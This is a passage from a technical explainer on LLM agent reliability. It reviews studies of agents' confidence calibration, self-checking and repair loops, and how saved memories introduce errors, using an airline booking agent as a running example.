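The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after training to use them. They looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong, where lower confidence is better. The table gives the average confidence in these wrong answers:

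| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the tools give. Faulty code often stops with an error message, which clearly shows that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns text that resembles the question, whether or not it contains the answer, and searching alone may raise the model's confidence.

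The airline's agent has tools of both kinds. It gets an error if it tries to charge a card that isn't on file, but if it searches for flights on the wrong Friday, it gets a list of real flights with no sign of a mistake.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Code also only partly remedies overconfidence, since the trained model was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong mathematical answers.

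### When an agent's rating is informative

Later work found better discrimination, at least once a run is over. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Discrimination at the last step averaged 0.85. Treating any answer with a final confidence below 0.9 as a failure caught 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong.

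The agents were still very overconfident, with an average final confidence of 65% and a calibration error of 0.34. Like the agent that rates its successes 95% and its failures 85%, they were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed, but their ratings for the two overlapped much more. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking runs but needs recalibration before it is used as a probability.

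Confidence ratings during the run were much less useful. Discrimination was no better than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, so an early rating describes a path that the agent may later drop. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of direction. They also found that restarting after a low final rating gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dipped during the run.

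A likely reason these results differ from Kaddour and colleagues' is that Li and colleagues' agents rated their own runs after seeing what their commands had returned, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers read a patch that they could not run. The difficulty of judging coding tasks doesn't fully explain the difference, because three of Li and colleagues' models reached a final discrimination of 0.79 to 0.87 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the models and tasks also differed between the studies, and nobody has directly tested whether seeing command output accounts for the difference.

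Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number may therefore be as useful as asking the agent, so it is worth checking whether long runs fail more often before relying on stated confidence.

### Training agents to give honest ratings

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately by rewarding it for doing so, but a badly designed reward can make the agent worse at its task. Xuan and colleagues tested a reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 or 0. After training with this reward, the small model had a calibration error of 0.09 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 22.3% instead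 of 43.1%.

The arithmetic suggests why. A wrong answer with zero confidence costs nothing, so giving up is safe. An agent that has a probability p of being right, and honestly states it, expects to earn

p − p(1 − p) = p².

Under that reward, an attempt with a 10% chance of being right is worth only 0.01 points, so the agent gains little by trying. Xuan and colleagues' reward gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer 0 or less, so the same attempt is worth at least 0.10. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5% and discrimination rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but the calibration error was still 0.30, so the model remained far too confident.

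Those ratings concern a single answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict at every step whether the whole run would succeed. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. Its discrimination, or how well it separated runs that would succeed from those that would fail, improved by only 0.05 to 0.10 in the first three steps.

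The agent learned mainly which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its ratings would therefore help an airline decide which requests to send to a person from the start, but would help less in deciding whether to accept a particular booking.

### Are newer models still overconfident?

Most agents are overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success before starting command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 15 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

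Anthropic's recent models are the main exception. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their own work after rebuilding a program from scratch, and compared these scores with the share of hidden tests the program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. The later GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to a program that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one program, both newer models gave themselves about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

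Sánchez found a similar split on 41 financial questions, asked three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. When Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90% or more, that figure was within 5 percentage points of its accuracy. The grader marked some correct answers wrong because of how the model had written them, so the real gap between GPT's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

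Both tests are small, and neither includes self-ratings from the GPT-6 models. Their results fit the broader improvement in calibration among Claude models, which also appears on Princeton's dashboard and in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). But an operator can't assume that a new model will be better calibrated, or even miscalibrated in the same direction as the last one.

A company needs to set a new threshold whenever it changes models, using graded runs of its own tasks. With a threshold of 90, it would have accepted some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and rejected two of Claude Opus 5's programs that passed 97% and 99.5% of the tests, because Opus gave each of them 86. The company should also keep checking a random sample of the work it accepts to find out how often a confident agent is wrong.

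## Checking and repairing work before finishing

An agent that doubts its work can check it and repair any errors before finishing, which is more useful than only reporting low confidence. Many agents do this unprompted, and some scaffolds add a separate checking step.

### From first candidate to stop

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The task is to complete a Coq proof that n + m = m + n. Coq is a language whose compiler checks proofs.

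1. The agent forms a candidate, which is a complete solution that it could submit. Here it writes a proof with no gaps.
2. It checks the candidate by running the compiler.
3. It detects an error, because the compiler rejects one line.
4. It repairs the proof by rewriting the faulty step.
5. It rechecks the new version, which compiles.
6. It stops.

A check may miss an error or raise a false alarm, and a repair may fail or damage work that was correct.

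The compiler gave this agent external feedback, meaning information it didn't already have. In intrinsic self-correction, the model only reviews its own answer. An airline's agent that miscounts the days and picks the wrong Friday may repeat the mistake when it rereads its plan, but a calendar tool would expose the error.

### When another round helps

Suppose a share p of an agent's answers are correct. In one round of correction, wrong answers become right at rate a, and right answers become wrong at rate b. The new share of correct answers is

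p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The round helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, so (1 − p)a must be larger than pb. That is true only when p is below a/(a + b). With more rounds, accuracy moves toward a/(a + b) from either side. For example, if a is 30% and b is 10%, the limit is 75%:

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 60% | 66% | 70% | 75% |
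| Stronger agent | 90% | 84% | 80% | 75% |

The same loop helps the weaker agent but harms the stronger one. In practice, a stronger agent usually has different rates, so its developers have to measure them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it with eight language models on eight datasets. They used rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. They also point out that if correct answers never change (b is zero), accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

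In this model, a and b stay the same from round to round, but in practice a may fall because the errors that survive a round are probably harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 kept improving through the third round, but a DeepSeek model gained little after the first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy was mostly flat after the first round. Rates from one round therefore predict the next round better than they predict the limit after many rounds.

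### The dispute over self-correction

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. *Reflexion* (2023), which has an agent write reflections on its failed attempts, reported gains of 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, 20 on HotpotQA's factual questions and up to 11 on programming problems. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, has a model repeatedly criticize and rewrite its own response. Its gains were modest on reasoning tasks but large on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. According to the figures reproduced in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat its original ones by 74.6% to 25.4%.

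Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on the answer key. In those experiments, the software compared each answer with the key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. Correct answers were therefore safe from revision, which sets b to zero. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of correction with and without the key:

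| | GPT-3.5, math | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, math | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| Corrected with the key | 84.3% | 89.7% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| Corrected without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% | 89.0% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every score fell below the first answer's score. Random guessing would also produce most of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on common-sense questions with the key. Those questions have five options, so a program that tried two of the other four at random after each wrong answer would fix half the errors and reach 88%.

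Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier comparisons. In one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt did. When they rewrote the original prompt, the first response scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. Earlier studies had also compared methods that call the model several times with a single call. With nine responses per math problem, having copies of a model debate their answers gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among independent answers gave 88.2%.

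Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and largely reconciled its conflicting results. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticize itself works on general tasks, though it can work when the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. Correction also works with reliable external feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or after large-scale training.

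Huang and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to only part of *Reflexion*. Kamoi and colleagues classify its HotpotQA experiments as unrealistic because they used the answer key. Its game and programming experiments used feedback from the game and running code, which a deployed agent could also have. Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair comparison must give the first attempt every resource that could have improved it. If only the correction step can search the web, for example, the gain may come from searching rather than correcting.

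### Why the task matters

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested self-correction without external feedback in five newer models, on several kinds of task (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, June 2026). The largest gains were on SAT problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula.

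Their published counts are enough to calculate a and b. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | a | b | a/(a + b) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 68% | 0.5% | 99% | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, open answers | 22% | 7% | 76% | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 34% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
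| Mistral Large, BBEH, multiple choice | 12% | 35% | 25% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE, multiple choice | 12% | 77% | 14% | 11.0% | 13.5% |

On SAT, DeepSeek recognized its correct answers and almost never changed them. On the expert questions, Haiku changed 77% of its correct answers, and its score rose slightly only because it had so few to lose. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can recognize its errors.

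These results partly overturn the earlier pessimism about self-correction. It improved results on every benchmark when pooled across the five models, and it helped more on the reasoning tasks that judges rated as easier to verify. But Stav and colleagues did not compare it with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, which may improve results more.

Whether revision helps depends as much on a model's starting accuracy as on the task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on grade-school math problems. It repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, and because it had so many errors to repair, its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. It also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones,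 but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started above about 87%, the level beyond which revision at those rates spoils more answers than it repairs.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on those reading questions and for 10 of 28 on the math problems. Zhang also tried revising only when features of the first answer suggested that revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, this raised accuracy from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising everything lowered it to 72.3%. For Qwen3-Coder on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the selective rule left it at 56.1%. These selective results are exploratory, but they suggest comparing a selective rule with both always revising and never revising.

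### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often reconsider a result along the way. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight of them on mathematics problems. Once a model had reached a possible answer, over 90% of its further reflections left the answer unchanged. These reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains don't include corrections the models made before reaching their first possible answer.

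A model's written reasoning may also not show the errors it corrected. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning about grade-school math problems. Models in the R1 family openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they gave the right final answer even though the error remained in the written reasoning.

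Repeatedly checking and revising an answer can make it worse, partly because a failed attempt in the prompt can lead the model to make a similar mistake in the next one. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it refined its answers, while a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models that failed an open-ended task and then reflected on it failed in the same way 85% of the time, and reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did.

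### Ten agents at the command line

An agent at a command line gets much better feedback than a model rereading an answer, because it can run its work. Luo and colleagues measured how well ten agents used this feedback. Each agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, in a simple scaffold with no instruction to check its work.

The researchers had three language models read the record of each run, mark when the agent first had a complete candidate, and classify the result of its next checks. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader to see whether the candidate was correct before the agent checked it. The agent received no information from the grader.

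The average results were:

- The agents checked 99.5% of their candidates.
- Their checks detected 61.4% of the wrong candidates.
- They successfully repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected.
- Success rose from 31.9% for the first candidates to 57.3% at the end of the runs, a gain of 25.4 points.

When a check flagged an error, the candidate was wrong 92.7% of the time, so agents should usually take such errors seriously. The main weaknesses were missed errors and failed repairs.

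The agents differed a great deal:

| Model | First candidate correct | Wrong candidates detected | Detected errors repaired | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

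The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of those they found. They probably detected a smaller share because their errors are subtler, while weaker agents make more obvious mistakes, such as writing programs that crash. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a similar difference on math problems, where calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

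Luo and colleagues emphasize that the share of errors an agent repaired correlates almost perfectly with its final success rate (0.98). But they count a repair only if the run succeeds, and both figures also reflect the agent's general ability, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching agents to repair errors would raise success by a similar amount.

Multiplying each agent's share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates accounts for only about 18.5 points of the 25-point gain. The rest seems to come from agents that improved a wrong candidate even though their check had found no error, or from labeling mistakes. The three judges marked the first candidate at exactly the same point in only 74% of runs. If they marked it too early, they counted unfinished work as a wrong candidate.

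Much of the gain is also ordinary debugging. In the Coq example, the agent compiled the proof for the first time during its check, and few programmers would expect a proof to be right before compiling it. The result shows that being able to run the work and fix it is very valuable, but not that an extra review of finished work would add 25 points.

### How much is "no error found" worth?

A company usually sees only an agent's report that its checks passed. How much this report is worth depends on how good the agent's work was before the check. The table applies the average rates from the ten agents, whose checks passed 90% of correct candidates and missed 39% of wrong ones, to 100 candidates:

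| | 32 of 100 correct | 80 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates that pass | 29 | 72 |
| Wrong candidates that pass | 26 | 8 |
| Share of passing candidates that are correct | 52% | 90% |

The first column is close to the result from Luo and colleagues, where 51.5% of the candidates that passed were correct. The check is no better in the second column, but it has far fewer wrong candidates to miss. An agent that accurate may also make subtler mistakes. At GPT-5.5's detection rate of 50%, the 90% would fall to about 88%.

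The airline should therefore trust "all checks passed" less on hard requests than on easy ones. If the agent gets 95% of simple seat changes right but only 30% of group rebookings, the message is strong evidence that a seat change was done correctly but weak evidence that a group rebooking was.

### Better checks, in better places

More checking doesn't always help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the tests that agents write for their own repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of tasks and wrote test files for 83.6%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote them for only 2.4%.

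They then reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and no change was statistically significant, but three models' use of tokens or model calls changed substantially. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out commands, so the result doesn't show that checking is useless. A test that an agent writes can also repeat the agent's own misunderstanding. If the agent thinks the passenger wants the 12th when she wants the 19th, its test that the booking is for the 12th will pass.

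A more independent check may catch more errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates a business agent made by Leni, Dastidar's employer. When the agent edits a spreadsheet, separate software recalculates every formula, and a small trained model compares the results with the request. If the small model finds a problem, the main model fixes it.

The whole system completed 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for the underlying model. The checking loop added 1.5 of those 11 percentage points, and prompts and other software added the rest. About 41 tasks were wrong before the loop ran. The loop caught about 8 of them and fixed 6, and Dastidar observed no cases where a false alarm broke correct work. When the main model compared the results itself, the loop fixed only 2 tasks. This fits the idea that models are bad at checking their own work, but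 the counts are small and come from the vendor.

The timing of a check also matters. *Vestrum* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better scaffolds and tries checks at different points in a run. One reviewer of finished answers rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9. The difference between repairs and breakages could be chance, but the reviewer clearly wasn't worth using. A check that compared each of the agent's notes with its source as the agent wrote it worked much better, repairing 17 of the 18 notes it examined during development. A check at that point can compare the work with specific evidence before an error spreads to later steps.

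Early checks are also useful for airline bookings because an agent may not be able to get back a seat it has given up, whereas it can rewrite a broken proof repeatedly. It should therefore compare the date, fare and passenger names with the request before it cancels the old reservation.

### Agreement without recovery

Some recovery tests restart agents from a saved failure and try several ways forward. Researchers may check whether the results are stable by measuring how often independent sets of runs agree on the best option. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this agreement can be high even when almost all attempts fail.

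In one experiment, three GPT-5.6 models tried to recover 12 failed Terminal-Bench runs by retrying, verifying the current result or handing over to a replacement agent. With one attempt per option, two sets of runs by the model Luna agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time. In every case of agreement, all three options had failed in both sets, so they tied for best with a score of zero. The chosen options succeeded in only 1.4% of further attempts.

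Longer tests don't fully solve the problem. Suppose options A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time in one setting, and 20% and 10% in another. One attempt at each gives:

| Result | 90% and 80% | 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 18% | 18% |
| Only B succeeds | 8% | 8% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 74% | 74% |

A record of which option won looks the same in both settings, no matter how many attempts there are, so only the success rates show whether the agent usually recovers or usually fails.

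The 1.4% is not a good estimate of Luna's ability to recover, because the three models failed to follow the test's protocol in 487 of their 864 attempts. The point about measurement still holds. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the actual success rates and the share of comparisons in which everything failed, alongside any measure of agreement.

### Does checking make an agent more consistent?

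A loop can raise the average success rate and still make an agent less consistent. Suppose an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half. Its developer adds a loop that repairs 30% of wrong results and spoils 10% of right ones, at the same rates on every task:

| | Success rate | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 50% | 50% |
| With the loop | 60% | 38% |
| With a loop that never spoils correct work | 65% | 51% |

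The ordinary loop raises the success rate by 10 points but lowers pass^3 by 12. On tasks it always solved before, the agent now succeeds 90% of the time, and succeeds three times in a row only 73% of the time. On tasks it never solved before, it now succeeds 30% of the time, so it rarely succeeds three times in a row. Real loops probably do less damage to easy tasks than this example assumes. But the example shows why a company that needs consistent results should worry more about the loop breaking correct work than the average success rate suggests.

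These studies mainly report average success rates, so there is little direct evidence on whether loops raise pass^k. Kansal and colleagues report that pass^3 on Claw-Eval rose from 51.6% to 64.6%, and pass@3 from 73.9% to 80.7%. But their method trains the lessons from repairs into the model, so the result doesn't show what checking achieves within a single run. The gains from retries with explanations on OSWorld don't show this either, because those retries relied on the grader.

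Checks also vary widely in how much computation they need. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one round of self-correction took three model calls instead of one, and two rounds took five. Running a compiler or reading back a reservation usually takes much less computation than another long review by the model, and gives the agent new information.

To measure a loop's effect, a developer can save a copy of the agent's work just before the check, then grade both that copy and the final result without showing the agent either grade. The number of results the loop repaired is a, and the number it spoiled is b.

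## Choosing what an agent remembers

Repairing a mistake during one run helps with the next only if the agent remembers the repair. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a coding assistant that crashes a build with a fix on Friday and tries the same fix on Monday. With a record of Friday's work, it could have tried something else. But an agent can also remember a mistake and repeat it.

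Memory within a run is whatever the scaffold keeps in the context, meaning the text that the model receives at each step. Memory across runs is whatever the agent saves for later tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, divide memory across runs into three types. For an airline's agent, these could be:

- Episodic memory: the record of a particular run, such as how the agent rebooked a passenger last Tuesday.
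- Semantic memory: facts, such as which partner airlines need a different booking tool.
- Procedural memory: rules and skills, such as checking the fare class before searching for flights. Developers can also train procedures into the model's weights.

A rule is usually inferred from one or more records of what happened, so it can be wrong even when those records are accurate.

### Where errors enter

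Both kinds of memory involve the same four steps, and each step can introduce an error:

| Step | Within a run | Across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The scaffold adds each call and result to the context, or the model writes itself a note. The note may contain the wrong date. | The agent saves the run or infers a rule from it. It may save a failed run as a success, or blame the wrong action for a failure. |
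| Retrieving | The scaffold chooses which earlier text to include in the next prompt. It may leave out the passenger's request for an aisle seat. | A search finds records that resemble the new task. It may find a similar request under a different fare. |
| Using | The model reads the text and acts. It may repeat a failed call that is still in front of it. | The model follows the record or rule. It may apply a rule for business fares to a basic economy ticket. |
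| Deleting | The scaffold trims or summarizes old text. It may drop the only sign that a payment is unresolved. | The agent removes old or unhelpful items. It may delete a rare but important exception. |

### Failed calls left in the context

When a tool call fails, the scaffold normally keeps the call and its error message in the context for the rest of the run. The message helps the model correct its next call but may do harm after that. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, in the household game ALFWorld.

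In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed calls, and 6.7% of the time when failed calls made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks cause more failed calls and also have lower success rates, so this comparison doesn't show that the text of the failed calls made the agent less likely to succeed.

The team therefore ran a controlled experiment. They took unfinished runs at a quarter and at half of their length and continued each one in several versions. One version kept its history unchanged. Others had one to three failed actions and their error messages added to the history, and others had the same number of neutral turns, matched in length to the failures. All versions continued from the same game state with the same number of actions left.

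The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged history. Each cell lists the result at a quarter of the run, then at half.

| Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

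Neutral text also lowered success, so part of the harm comes from length alone. The failures lowered it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. Three repeats at the quarter mark gave almost the same figures, but they used the same tasks, so they don't show how much the effect varies between tasks. The effect seems real but is far smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, most of which probably reflects task difficulty.

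Deleting the most recent failed turn from an agent's history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain is hard to interpret because it comes from a different set of runs, those with at least two failures. Deletion also shortens the history, and the experiment did not test the effect of deleting neutral turns instead. Many of these agents may have been stuck repeating an invalid action, and deleting the examples of it may have broken the loop.

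These controlled results come from one small model in one game. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also succeeded less often in runs with errors, but the team didn't edit those models' histories. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, earlier errors had much less effect on models that reason before answering, so deleting errors may help the strongest current agents less.

A scaffold could reasonably drop a failed call once the agent has made a corrected one, if the failed call changed nothing. But if a payment tool times out after charging the card, deleting that call would remove the agent's only reason to check for a charge. Trimming history more generally helped SWE-agent but hurt the agents in Shubhra Mittal's experiments.

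### Notes on top of the conversation

Some scaffolds let the agent write notes to itself during a run. Khanal and colleagues gave their ten models a tool for saving notes and included every saved note in the prompt at each later step. On tasks that take a person 30 minutes or more, the notes didn't help any of the models. With partial credit included, Kimi K2.5's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2's from 0.71 to 0.58. The other eight models' scores fell by between 0 and 0.08.

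The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but that split is somewhat arbitrary. GLM-4.5 Air and DeepSeek V3 both lost 0.03, yet the paper counts only GLM-4.5 Air as harmed.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that developers should not add such notes by default. Their conclusion is fair for this design, in which the model received the notes in addition to the conversation history. The notes probably repeated much of what the model already had. Writing them used up steps, and they made runs more likely to hit the scaffold's token limit. Notes that replace old history might work better, but the experiment didn't test them.

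### Copying past runs, mistakes included

Xiong and colleagues studied what happens when an agent saves its own runs and uses them as examples. They tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each worked through more than a thousand tasks in sequence, and before each task it retrieved between one and four similar past tasks with their solutions. The agents started with 100 to 180 saved examples and followed one of four policies for adding more:

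| Policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every run made two of the agents clearly worse than saving nothing. Xiong and colleagues argue that agents copy the examples they retrieve, including the errors, and then save the new errors as examples. As evidence, they show that an agent's solution resembled the retrieved solution more closely when the two tasks were more alike. That pattern alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct solutions.

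A second experiment is more convincing. The team let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its saved solutions with correct ones, and performance rose at once. When the agent saved every run, or every run that the language model approved, the performance gap between using its own examples and using the corrected ones grew over time. The errors in memory were therefore reducing performance, and their effect accumulated.

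Whether deletion helped also depended on the quality of the check. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results by the correct answers, deletion raised success by 0.9 to 4.3 points across the three agents. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the network agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it removed good examples. Deleting rarely retrieved examples was safer. It shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points.

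The best policy in the table relied on correct answers, which a company doesn't have for most of its work. An airline could approximate them by reading back the finished booking or using cases that staff have checked. The agent's own report of success would be a poor substitute, because most agents are overconfident.

### Errors from rewriting

Records of whole runs are long, so many systems condense them into short facts or rules and revise these as new information arrives. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, identify three kinds of error in this rewriting:

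- Omission: the memory leaves out something important. One system recorded when a band formed but dropped its split and reunions.
- Corruption: the memory changes a fact. Another entry moved Voltaire from the 18th century to the 17th.
- Hallucination: the memory adds something without support. One system received sample commands, including one about adding an email address to a contact list, and recorded that the user had done these things.

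Omission was the most common of the three errors. Even after the team trained a model to avoid all three, it left out something important in 8.1% of its updates, compared with 0.14% for corruption and 0.01% for hallucination. The best earlier system had an omission rate of about 13.5%. A language model judged these errors, and the tests used documents and conversations, not tasks with tools.

For an agent that follows rules, an omission can be as bad as a false statement. If the airline's agent learns that it may waive a fee "when the airline cancels the flight" and a later revision drops the last six words, the remaining rule lets the agent waive fees that the airline should collect.

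Repeated rewriting makes such losses more likely. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that kept merging new runs into a written memory. Their success rose briefly or leveled off, then declined, sometimes below that of the same agent without memory. The researchers also gave the system the same set of runs either all at once or in batches. The resulting memories differed in quality, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

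### Saved runs, saved rules or temporary guidance?

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared memory designs directly in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and updated its memory as it worked. After each round, the team froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks.

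Some agents saved whole runs, some saved rules inferred from the runs, and some saved both. A fourth design, which the paper calls Anti-Persistence, saves only runs and their outcomes and writes new guidance for each task:

1. The agent looks up how well different uses of memory worked on similar tasks.
2. It chooses one of them. It can read past runs directly, extract a pattern from successes, draw up a plan, or work out what to avoid from failures.
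3. It retrieves suitable runs and, unless it is reading them directly, writes the guidance.
4. It does the task, saves the new run and its outcome, and discards the guidance.

In the paper's illustration, the agent must heat an egg and put it on the table. It finds a failed run in which it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, and another in which it put a potato on the table before heating it. It writes itself advice to pick the egg up first and heat it before placing it, and deletes this advice afterward.

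The table gives the success rate on the separate tasks after ten rounds, averaged over three repetitions of the experiment. ExpeL is an earlier method that keeps a list of general rules.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | ExpeL | Runs | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 7.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 38.0% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
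| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
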